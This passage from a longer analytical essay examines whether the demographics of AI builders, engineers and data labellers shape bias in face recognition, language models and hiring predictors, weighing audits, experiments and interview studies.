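| Women | Scarce | 2 to 5 times the rate for men |
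| Black people | Scarce | Among the highest for West and East Africans; raised for African Americans |
| Native Americans | Scarce | Highest of all groups in US police mugshots |
| East Asian people | Asian graduates overrepresented | Among the highest, except with some Chinese algorithms |
| Elderly people | Rarely counted | Higher than for middle-aged adults |

The first three rows fit the claim that systems work worse for groups scarce among builders, but the East Asian row does not. Splitting the broad category "Asian" used in American statistics would not remove the mismatch, because false positives were also more common for South Asians. Having many engineers from a group evidently does not guarantee that software works well for it.

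Some results seem to favour a scarce group. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest false-negative rate of any race. Grother and colleagues warn that this might reflect the time that passed between photographs, since ageing makes faces harder to match. The algorithms might also give higher similarity scores to any two black faces, which would lead to fewer false negatives but more false positives. An earlier study by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators found that combination. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, however, false-negative rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

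A clearer case outside face recognition is David Rozado's 2025 test of hiring decisions, in which 22 language models tended to choose women over men with identical qualifications.

A system can also treat a group differently without making a mistake. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested Google's image-labelling service on official portraits of members of the US Congress and pictures the members had posted on Twitter. The service gave images of women three times as many labels about physical appearance as it gave images of men. The labels could all be correct and still differ by gender, because the service reports only a few of the many things that are true of a picture. The service also failed to detect women far more often than men. Schwemmer and colleagues found similar patterns in Amazon's and Microsoft's services and attribute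 these patterns to women's lower status in the wider society, which is a common-cause explanation.

### What happened after *Gender Shades*

Much of the argument about builders goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Later writers often confuse this task with recognising who someone is.

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one standard test collection and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They chose countries where many members were women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru calculated error rates for each combination of skin type and sex.

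*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same three companies' products and added two others, from Amazon and Kairos, a small company. The first four columns of figures below are error rates from the original 2017 test. The last two are the gaps between each program's best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
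|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 21 | 2 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 34 | 4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34 | 17 |

Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, identified the gender of darker men slightly more accurately than that of lighter men. But it got nearly every man right and many women wrong, as a program that leans towards answering "male" would, so its result for darker men does not show that its builders took special care over them.

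Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so within about six months. Error rates for darker women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower in the new versions. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women, respectively, and no lighter men.

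Large companies do not replace their workforces in eight months, so most of this improvement must have happened with mostly the same builders. IBM and Microsoft both publicly emphasized training data, and only Microsoft also emphasized diversity in hiring. This type of error, then, could be reduced without changing the workforce once somebody had measured it and published the companies' names.

The founder of Kairos, a face-recognition company, wrote that being a minority founder in that business gave him a personal stake in the issue. His company's program still had a higher error rate for darker-skinned women than any of the three that the first audit had named. He was only one person, and his small company had less data and money than Microsoft, but his personal stake had not been enough to fix the product.

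The follow-up is weaker evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't tell whether the whole industry was improving anyway. The companies might also have tuned their programs to portraits like those in the test. Error rates also depended on which answers were counted. IBM counted only answers in which its program had at least 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%.

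Even so, the case that builders' identity matters is stronger here than the product updates suggest. Black women wrote both the original audit and the follow-up. Earlier researchers had found parts of the problem. A 2012 study found that face recognition worked less well on women, black people and young adults. In 2015 NIST reported that nine programs for guessing sex did worse on women, but it used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study concluded that ethnicity made no difference, after dividing everyone into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". None of these studies singled out darker-skinned women, on whom the programs failed most.

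The audit also changed what others measured. Grother and colleagues at NIST write that they ran their own study to look for similar effects in face recognition. Developers now use NIST's results to find and correct differences between groups, so the testers' identity may have affected many more systems than the three they audited. Gebru also worked in the industry, at Microsoft Research, when the paper came out. But someone else might have run the same test a year later, since NIST had begun giving developers figures on demographic differences in 2017, before *Gender Shades* appeared.

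### Face analysis now

Face recognition's accuracy has improved much more than its equality across groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's results. On one standard test, the lowest error rate fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. But among the ten most accurate systems in March 2025, false positives were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. They were 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

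The gap is larger at the extremes, where the top system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or in how often officials attach the wrong name. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation that differences between racial groups in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but he also sees data that NIST does not.

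Whether a ratio of 23 matters depends on how common the errors are. If a system errs once in a billion attempts for one group and 23 times in a billion for another, hardly anyone will notice. Errors are far more common in a police search that starts from a blurred picture, and there the same ratio could put many more people from one group under suspicion. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, and most of those arrested were black.

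The Federation also followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, the French company Idemia and the American company ROC reduced the differences by region, sex and age. At SenseTime, a Chinese company, all three differences grew. The other four had mixed results. These companies sell the same product and take the same public test, yet some moved in opposite directions. A common cause such as wider social inequality can't easily explain that, so something inside the companies must matter.

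Companies have ways to reduce bias other than changing the makeup of their staff. Japan had the lowest share of women among AI authors and inventors in Zeki's count, but Toshiba, a Japanese company, was one of the three that narrowed the gap between women and men. In 2019 Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups in some algorithms for searching a database. Toshiba and NEC, also Japanese, made two of them, presumably without many black engineers. Idemia made another and had publicly described how. These comparisons are between countries and companies, not teams, so they can't rule out that the makeup of the staff also has an effect.

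Better data is probably part of the answer. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the laboratory's current results page, explains that a group's scarcity in training photographs can shift its similarity scores and produce false positives. But the Federation describes experiments in which balanced data did not lead to equal accuracy, and some in which less balanced data gave less biased results. It can also be hard to tell whether a collection is balanced. One had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the picture.

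Differences between groups are also shrinking in a related task, estimating someone's age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that these differences were smaller in the newest algorithms.

A recent British case shows that builders may have little control over their system's errors. British police search a national database of custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, using software from a company called Cognitec. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, published a test of the software. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that searches returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for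 women. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the analysts found these rates at a lower setting of the software, which accepts weaker resemblances as matches.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that has no statistically significant bias, according to another report in the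 AI Incident Database.

A more diverse team at Cognitec would not have changed what the police wanted from the software. An audit embarrassed Microsoft and IBM into acting within months, but the police, who learned of the bias privately, kept it. Pressure to reduce bias seems to work only when the bias is made public or the customer prefers a less biased product.

### Developers in different countries

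Face recognition developers in different countries have produced systems that favour different people, as we would expect if builders' backgrounds shape AI systems. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011), by P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, compared a combination of eight algorithms from Western countries with a combination of five from East Asia. With a strict threshold for declaring a match, the Western combination was better at recognising white faces and the East Asian one was better at recognising East Asian faces. In a second test, both did better on white faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western combination.

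Grother and colleagues found the same pattern eight years later. Most algorithms produced many more false positives for East Asian people than for Eastern Europeans, but several Chinese algorithms produced few for East Asian people, sometimes fewer than for white people.

Grother and colleagues interpret this result by treating a developer's location as a stand-in for the race of the people in its training photographs, though they did not analyse causes. A Chinese company can easily get photographs of Chinese people. Its customers are largely Chinese and would return a product that confused them with one another. Its engineers are mostly Chinese too. Because all of these factors differ between China and the United States, the result does not prove that having East Asian engineers makes software work for East Asian people.

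The American AI industry offers a rough way to separate the effect of builders from the effect of data and customers, because it employs many people of Asian descent but its data and customers differ from China's. If having East Asian builders were enough, American software should have done well on East Asian faces. The high error rates of software made outside China suggest that data and customers matter more. The comparison is rough because nobody has published the makeup of the American face-recognition teams, and engineers from a group may need to be in a majority, or in charge, before their backgrounds make a difference. A much better test would compare teams in the two countries working with the same photographs for the same customer.

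Language models allow a similar comparison of values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, from activists to heads of state, using a prompt that didn't mention opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked how positive or negative the writer seemed about the person. They repeated this in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. They then tagged the figures by ideology and averaged the ratings for each tag.

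A scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 55% of the variation in the results. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minorities and human rights, while models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively unfavourable to them. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did.

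The language of the question also made a difference. A model has the same builders whether people question it in Arabic or French, so differences between builders can't explain this effect. It probably comes from differences in what people have written in each language. Buyl and colleagues found that a model's region mattered as well as the language, which they take as a sign that design choices play a part, such as which texts to train on and how to train the model's behaviour afterwards.

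Those choices may reflect the law or the target market rather than the builders' own views. Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require its output to uphold "core socialist values", so an engineer in Beijing who admires the Hong Kong opposition would still have to build a compliant model. Alibaba's and Baidu's models differed considerably even though both companies are Chinese. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese users and Alibaba at an international audience.

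The differences among American models are the hardest to explain by who the builders are. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at the opposite end. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. These companies compete for many of the same engineers, and it would be surprising if Anthropic's staff shared Musk's politics. Buyl and colleagues knew where each company was based but did not measure what any creator believed, so the study can't show whether creators' beliefs explain the differences, and its title goes beyond what was tested. They say they did not aim to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they work.

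Results for Teuken, a model from a European consortium, suggest that builders can steer a system's values when they set out to. Its developers designed it to reflect European values better than models centred on English, and it was an outlier towards the progressive end in French and Spanish. That shows the effect of a shared aim more than of the developers' nationality, although the two are related. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced the leading ones several times, so the rankings may well be out of date.

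### Do inventors serve people like themselves?

The best evidence that inventors' identity matters comes from medicine. In *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson used software to analyse the text of American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health, a difference that held across decades and research areas. They concluded that thousands of inventions for women were never made, partly because too few inventors were women.

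The 35% is a relative difference. If 10% of men's patents concerned women's health, for example, 13.5% of women's patents would. Most inventions by women would still be about something else, and men would still produce most of the inventions for women, because there are many more male inventors. The comparison also can't establish that being a woman caused the choice of subject. Women who want to work on women's health may be especially likely to become biomedical inventors, in which case recruiting more women in general would have a smaller effect. Still, the finished products differed with who made them, which is the kind of evidence the first link requires, and AI research has none as good.

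Research topics can also vary with a scientist's race. In a 2019 study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, Travis Hoppe and colleagues found that black scientists more often proposed research on health disparities and on communities of patients. Reviewers were less likely to fund those topics, which accounted for more than 20% of the gap in funding rates between black and white applicants. So funders can limit how much a more diverse group of researchers changes what gets studied.

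For AI itself, the evidence is only indirect. In *He Said, She Said* (2012), Adam Vogel and Dan Jurafsky analysed papers on natural language processing, the field that later produced chatbots. Women published more on dialogue, discourse and sentiment, and men published more on parsing, formal semantics and finite-state models. But these topics don't divide into women's needs and men's needs as medical topics can. A better parser, for example, helps both women and men if it handles their language.

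The type of organisation also seems to matter. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, when researchers discovered how well neural networks ran on graphics chips, large technology firms published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than Ahmed and Wahed's model predicted they would have without that discovery. Universities ranked between 201st and 300th in the world published about 14 fewer than predicted. The large firms also concentrated more on deep learning than universities did, partly because they had more computing power, according to Ahmed and Wahed. Historically black universities and those serving Hispanic students were scarce at the leading AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed cite the argument that diverse researchers would reduce bias, but they did not test it or record the researchers'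 identities.

The patent result should apply best to AI builders who are free to choose their problems. Academics looking for research topics have much the same freedom as biomedical inventors, and so do auditors deciding which groups to compare. *Gender Shades* looks much like an invention that serves people similar to its makers. An engineer told to lower the error rate on a fixed set of photographs has far less freedom, so we can infer little from the patents about what a different engineer would do. Much of the work on the largest models is probably closer to this engineer's. Evidence about that work has to come from giving different people the same task and comparing what they produce.

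## Do different builders produce differently biased models?

In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 engineers each wrote a program for the same task, and the women's programs were no less biased than the men's. The researchers concluded that most of the bias came from the training data. This is evidence against the simplest version of the first link, in which a woman's code treats women better because a woman wrote it. It is much weaker evidence about teams, because every engineer worked alone, and weak evidence about the people who choose a system's purpose and data, because the researchers had already chosen both.

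### Four hundred engineers, one assignment

About 80% of the engineers were in a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. The rest were freelancers the researchers hired online. The freelancers averaged 3.9 years of work experience and the bootcamp participants 1.2 years, although 31% of the bootcamp participants had already been software engineers at a household-name company.

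Each engineer wrote a program to predict someone's score on a maths test from the kind of details that appear on a job application. The programs trained on records from an OECD survey that tests adults' numeracy, then predicted scores for 20,000 other people, making 8.2 million predictions in all. Those people had taken the test, so Cowgill and colleagues could check every prediction against a real score. Employers usually can't do this because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

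Chance decided which of four conditions each engineer worked under:

| Training data | Help |
|---|---|
| Skewed | None |
| Representative | None |
| Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| Skewed | The reminder, plus a short jargon-free guide to correcting for a skewed sample |

*Biased Programmers?*, the trial's public registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program that learns from such a sample will tend to underrate women. The trial then tested all the programs on the same representative data, so an engineer who corrected for the skew could expect a better mark or a bigger bonus. Many real jobs offer no such reward. A company that tests its model on data with the same skew as the training data may never notice the problem, because the biased model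 will look accurate.

To measure bias, the researchers changed only an applicant's gender and compared the program's two predictions. For example, if a program predicted 270 points for a man and 262 for an otherwise identical woman, being a woman lowered her prediction by 8 points.

Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. About a third of the benefit came from extra effort, since these engineers spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives. The reminder made programs more accurate, mostly by reducing the scatter in their predictions rather than the bias. The technical guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most who received it did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than engineers who had only the reminder. Understanding the guide seems to have mattered more than the engineer's gender, although the experiment randomized only who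 received the guide, and those who understood it were probably better engineers to begin with.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code, or that engineers with low scores on an implicit association test did. The test is a timed sorting exercise, used here to measure how readily people link men with careers. These results are some evidence against the idea that programmers' private stereotypes make their programs biased.

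This null result is weaker evidence than the experiment's 8.2 million predictions might suggest. A test of whether women write less biased programs counts each engineer once, and there were roughly 115 women and 285 men. By the usual rule of thumb, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much bias varies from one program to another. It could easily miss a smaller gap.

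The experiment is decent evidence against a large effect of the engineer's gender but almost no evidence about the engineer's race. Only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people, were black or Latino, which leaves about five in each condition. A racial gap would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations, twice what a gender gap would need to be, to have the same chance of being detected. The audits also changed only gender, so they could not test whether black engineers' programs treated black applicants more fairly.

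VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its story because it had misinterpreted the paper. The corrected version still concludes that more diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", which confuses bias with a separate finding about errors.

### What averaging fixes

Two men's programs tended to make similar mistakes. If one man's program predicted too high a score for a person, another man's was more likely than a woman's to do the same. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore gave better results than averaging two men's.

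The arithmetic shows why this works, and also why it does nothing about bias. Suppose that each of two programs misses a person's true score by a shared amount *b*, plus an amount of its own, *u*₁ or *u*₂. The separate amounts average out to zero over many people. They have variance *v*, which measures how widely they scatter, and correlation *r*, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. The average of the two predictions misses by

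*b* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2

and the variance of the part after *b* is

(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*)/4 = *v*(1 + *r*)/2.

The variance falls to 0.75*v* with a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.55*v* with a correlation of 0.1. As an illustration, suppose the correlation is 0.5 for programs built by two men and 0.1 for programs built by a man and a woman. The mixed pair's average prediction then varies less, but *b* is the same for both pairs. If both programs in a pair underrate women by 10 points, their average does too.

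A common measure of total error, the mean squared error, adds the variance to the square of the bias. With a bias of 10 points and a variance of 100, the results are:

| | Variance | Bias squared | Total | Share of the total due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Two engineers, correlation 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 175 | 57% |
| Two engineers, correlation 0.1 | 55 | 100 | 155 | 65% |

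The mixed pair is the most accurate, but bias makes up a larger share of its remaining error. Adding more engineers would reduce the scatter further, but women would still be 10 points short.

Averaging could reduce bias if the two programs were biased in opposite directions. But if one underrated women by 10 points and the other by 4, the average would underrate them by 7, and women would do better if the company used only the second program. The women in the experiment did not write less biased programs than the men, so there was little to gain this way.

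The formula doesn't include gender, either. A manager who wanted accuracy could measure which programs' errors were least alike and average their predictions, and the best pair might both be written by men. Gender is a rough guide to who will make different mistakes, and it may be a poorer one now than in 2019, when the experiment began. If engineers of every background ask the same AI model to draft their code, their errors will probably be more alike.

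### An experiment without teams

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, object that the experiment can't show what diversity does for a team, because no participant worked in one. The researchers who ran it had also set the prediction task, the measure of success and the variables in advance, and disguised the variables' names. A woman who knew from experience why some capable women have few maths credentials would have struggled to apply that knowledge to variables without meaningful names.

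On their account, diversity might help a team because its members know different things. No one person is good at every part of a difficult problem, and people from similar backgrounds tend to have the same gaps, so a mixed group can handle more of the problem even if its members are individually a little less able. This works only where differences in background come with differences in knowledge that matter for the task, and where the task leaves room to use them. People doing a simple job don't need a second perspective, and people following a rigid procedure can't use one. Predicting maths scores from unnamed columns looks like a rigid procedure.

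Diversity might also change how people talk to each other, even if they all know the same things. People who seem alike tend to assume they think alike, so they leave out information they suppose everyone has. They also feel pressure to agree, and they accept one another's claims too readily. When colleagues seem different, people expect disagreement, and they share more information and check more claims. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite experiments in which mixed groups got more answers right while feeling less comfortable and less sure of themselves. Cowgill and colleagues could not have detected this effect because the engineers in their study worked alone.

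Much of what makes a system biased also happens before anyone writes code. The health algorithm that favoured white patients, for example, used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care and less money was spent on treating them, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. People chose to predict cost, and a doctor who had worked in a poor black neighbourhood might have objected. In the maths experiment, the researchers made the equivalent decision themselves.

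Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that studies pooling many results find that diversity's effects on performance range from positive to slightly negative. Diversity is less likely to help in a steep hierarchy, under leaders who don't support minority staff, or among colleagues who dislike difference. The discomfort that comes with better answers can also do damage over time if a dominant group responds by keeping newcomers out. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite an analysis of three decades of American doctoral dissertations, which found that students from underrepresented groups were more likely to produce novel work but less likely to get academic jobs for it. They warn that a company that adds one or two people to an otherwise uniform team and waits for its models to improve may be setting those people up to fail.

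Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee insight into its problems either. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on philosophers who hold that a person reaches a marginalised group's standpoint by engaging with the issues, and that membership only makes this more likely. On that view, counting the women on a team is a crude way to measure its insight into the problems women face.

The objection is good, but it only shows that the experiment leaves a question open. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga rely mostly on research about organisations, scientific teams and laboratory groups, none of which compares the bias of AI systems built by different teams. They also concede that the experiment resembles many real jobs, in which engineers receive a problem that somebody else has defined. The null result still applies to those engineers. If builders' identity affects model bias, it probably does so mainly through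 the people who decide what to build, what to predict and which data to use. These people are often senior, and women are especially scarce in senior AI jobs.

### Twenty-seven pairs of students

A more recent experiment did let people talk, and it was about deciding what to build. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 27 pairs of software engineering students a list of 24 possible features for a bank's AI loan system. Each pair had about an hour to agree on a priority for every feature, from 1 (don't implement) to 4 (high priority).

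Three reviewers had sorted the features beforehand. Eight promoted fair treatment, for example by considering other kinds of evidence for customers with little credit history. Eight risked unfairness, for example by flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The other eight had nothing to do with fairness. After the task, the students filled in a private form about themselves. In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and the researchers called these pairs diverse. In the other 14, both students were heterosexual.

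An error meant rejecting a fair feature or giving an unfair one top priority.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Errors | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The most interesting difference is that the diverse pairs rejected more of the unfair features. But they also promoted fewer of the fair ones. Both differences would appear if these pairs simply rated everything lower. The ratings of the eight neutral features would help show whether they did, but the reported measures leave those features out.

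The gap in errors is tiny, with 28 among the 13 diverse pairs and 32 among the 14 others. The published figures also contain a mistake as large as this gap. With 16 fairness-related features to rate, the diverse pairs could give at most 208 ratings and the others 224, but the published averages imply 207 and 225. If every pair rated every feature, subtracting the other results leaves 29 errors among the diverse pairs and 31 among the rest, or 2.23 and 2.21 per pair. The diverse pairs would then have made very slightly more errors per pair.

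The title says that diversity "promotes" fairness, a claim the study's design can't support. The researchers paired students at random but did not assign diversity at random, and they chose afterwards which kind to study. Magalhães and colleagues had asked about gender, race, disability, neurodivergence, social class and sexual orientation, and they picked sexual orientation because it split the pairs into groups of similar size. That is a defensible reason, and better than picking whichever trait gave the best result, but the groups may have differed in other ways. If the diverse pairs included more women, for instance, gender might explain the difference in fairness.

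Magalhães and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical tests and say they don't claim to generalise to other populations. Yet elsewhere they call the difference in errors "not statistically significant", although they ran no test. They also conclude that inclusive teams contribute directly to fairer AI systems, though no pair in the study built an AI system.

The students' explanations of how they worked are more suggestive. Members of diverse pairs more often described debate, and one pair said it needed rules for breaking ties. Other pairs tended to describe smooth agreement. This is roughly what Fazelpour and De-Arteaga would expect from a diverse group. But their explanation depends on people seeing each other as different, and students may not have known their partner's sexual orientation, which the study did not reveal to them.

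### What developers believe

In interview studies, developers often say that diverse teams build fairer systems. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* reports on 2024 interviews with 25 people working on four AI projects at one large software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees credited diversity with exposing hidden assumptions, encouraging empathy and improving decisions. Some said that mixed teams had noticed defaults that reflected men's experience.

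In the most useful example, an interviewee said that having a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system and to stop treating accessibility as a side issue. This links a specific design change to a specific person, and a hearing team would plausibly have missed the problem. But the colleague's experience bore directly on the product. It would be much harder to say what a deaf engineer's experience adds to a model that predicts equipment failures at an oil company.

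*Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, which lists uniform teams as a warning sign of bias, probably draws on the same interviews. The company's size, the four projects, the dates and the demographic breakdown of the 25 participants all match. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence. They also share two authors, Ronnie de Souza Santos and Cleyton Magalhães, with the experiment on student pairs, so much of this recent research comes from one group.

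Four of the six warning signs in *Bias Smells* are technical. For example, developers described training on pictures with plain backgrounds and relying on overall accuracy when the model got an entire category wrong, both of which a team of any makeup could do.

For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation, Micarah Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners. They wanted more diverse participation in AI development and more accountability, and said deadlines and budgets crowded out concerns about fairness. If these pressures are typical, a diverse team may notice a problem but still release the product without fixing it.

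None of these researchers measured a model's bias or compared the interviewees' systems with those from less diverse teams. The interviewees can recall times when a colleague caught something, but they can't know which biases everyone missed or what a different team would have noticed.

### Who labels the data

The clearest measured differences between builders are among labellers, the people who rate text, images and chatbot replies for training. Chatbot developers often collect ratings of replies and train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. If women and men rate the same reply differently, the choice of labellers could change the model.

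Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this from beginning to end. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness and other qualities. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. These figures are differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, so the gap in average scores was probably smaller. Race made no clear difference to toxicity ratings, but Black participants rated replies as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

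The set-up probably made such differences easier to find, because all the prompts concerned gender and the replies came from a small model without safety training. Women and men might well disagree less about replies to questions on other topics, such as tax.

Women also see more harm in some AI-generated pictures, according to *Just a strange pic* (2025). Their scores were still higher after the researchers removed pictures of women, so reactions to those pictures don't fully explain the difference.

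Other recent work finds weaker effects or none. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed several large collections of ratings of offensive and hateful comments. In the two that they analysed in full, no trait of the raters, such as gender, age or race, had a clear effect by itself once they accounted for some individuals being harsher than others. In one of the collections, 262 people gave about 50 ratings each. If an analysis treats those ratings as independent, a few harsh women can make women in general look harsher. An earlier study of the same collection had found differences by gender and age.

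Their method deliberately pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could hide a modest difference. Ali and colleagues also allowed for harsh and lenient individuals and still found a gap between women and men, so the statistics can't fully explain why the results differ. Maurer and colleagues did find some effects that depended on the comment. For example, hateful words affected older raters' ratings more. They warn that patterns varied a great deal between collections, so a gap in one is not a reason to expect the same gap in another.

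Safety ratings may depend less on raters' demographics than other ratings do. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets and reports the weakest link between demographics and ratings in the safety dataset, in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations.

Even where groups differ on average, their members disagree among themselves, so one woman hired to represent women's views will mostly contribute her own. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.38 among women and the same among men.

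A higher rating isn't necessarily a better one, either. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) examines whether raters give higher scores to worse content. Scores from people aged 18 to 24 followed severity most closely, while scores from LGBTQ+ raters and raters for whom religion was important followed it less closely. But the paper measured severity by the collective judgement of all the raters, so a minority that recognised a slur most people had never heard of would appear to be bad at judging severity.

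Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think likely targets of hate speech may be better at recognising it, since the majority often doesn't notice demeaning language. If so, a company might want these people to make up a larger share of its labellers than of the population. It would also be asking them to spend their days reading abuse of people like themselves.

Instructions may matter more than identity. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study in which some raters received prompts to draw on their own experience as they judged how harmful something was. The average harm ratings were:

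| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with lived experience | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Raters without it | 3.08 | 2.68 |

The prompts raised ratings by 0.28 among people with lived experience and by 0.40 among people without it. The two groups differed by only 0.20 without prompts and 0.08 with them. Raters without the experience who received prompts gave higher ratings than raters with it who received none. With 104 participants, the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a company could get much of the effect of changing its labellers by changing the instructions it gives them. The people who write the instructions would then have more influence than the labellers.

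### From ratings to a trained model

A difference between labellers matters for model bias only if it carries through to the trained model, and in Ali and colleagues' experiment some of it did. They trained separate copies of seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of women's and men's ratings. The copies trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. Because the copies of each model started out the same and went through the same training, the difference came from who had rated the replies. This is direct evidence for part of the first link.

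The effect on the finished model would normally be much smaller. Ali and colleagues compared ratings from women only with ratings from men only, the largest possible contrast. If the effect grows in proportion to women's share of the labellers, raising that share from 50% to 60% would improve toxicity by about a third of a percentage point. In the United States, women already make up about half of data annotators, so they are not underrepresented in the one building job in which Ali and colleagues found an effect. The leading laboratories' models are also far larger and learn from many other sources, and nobody has shown that the gap would be the same size in those models.

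Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better on emotional awareness than models trained on black participants' ratings. Black participants had already found the original replies more emotionally aware, so their ratings probably left less to correct in training. Whether the lower-scoring models are actually worse depends on whose idea of emotional awareness the test uses. Adding labellers from an underrepresented group changes what a model learns, but does not necessarily improve its score on an outside test.

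How a company combines ratings can matter more than who gives them. Many developers settle disagreements by majority vote. If a group makes up 10% of labellers and three randomly chosen labellers rate each reply, the group's members will form a majority on only 2.8% of replies and can be outvoted on the rest. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. A five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a choice between two options, and the training method made an even larger difference.

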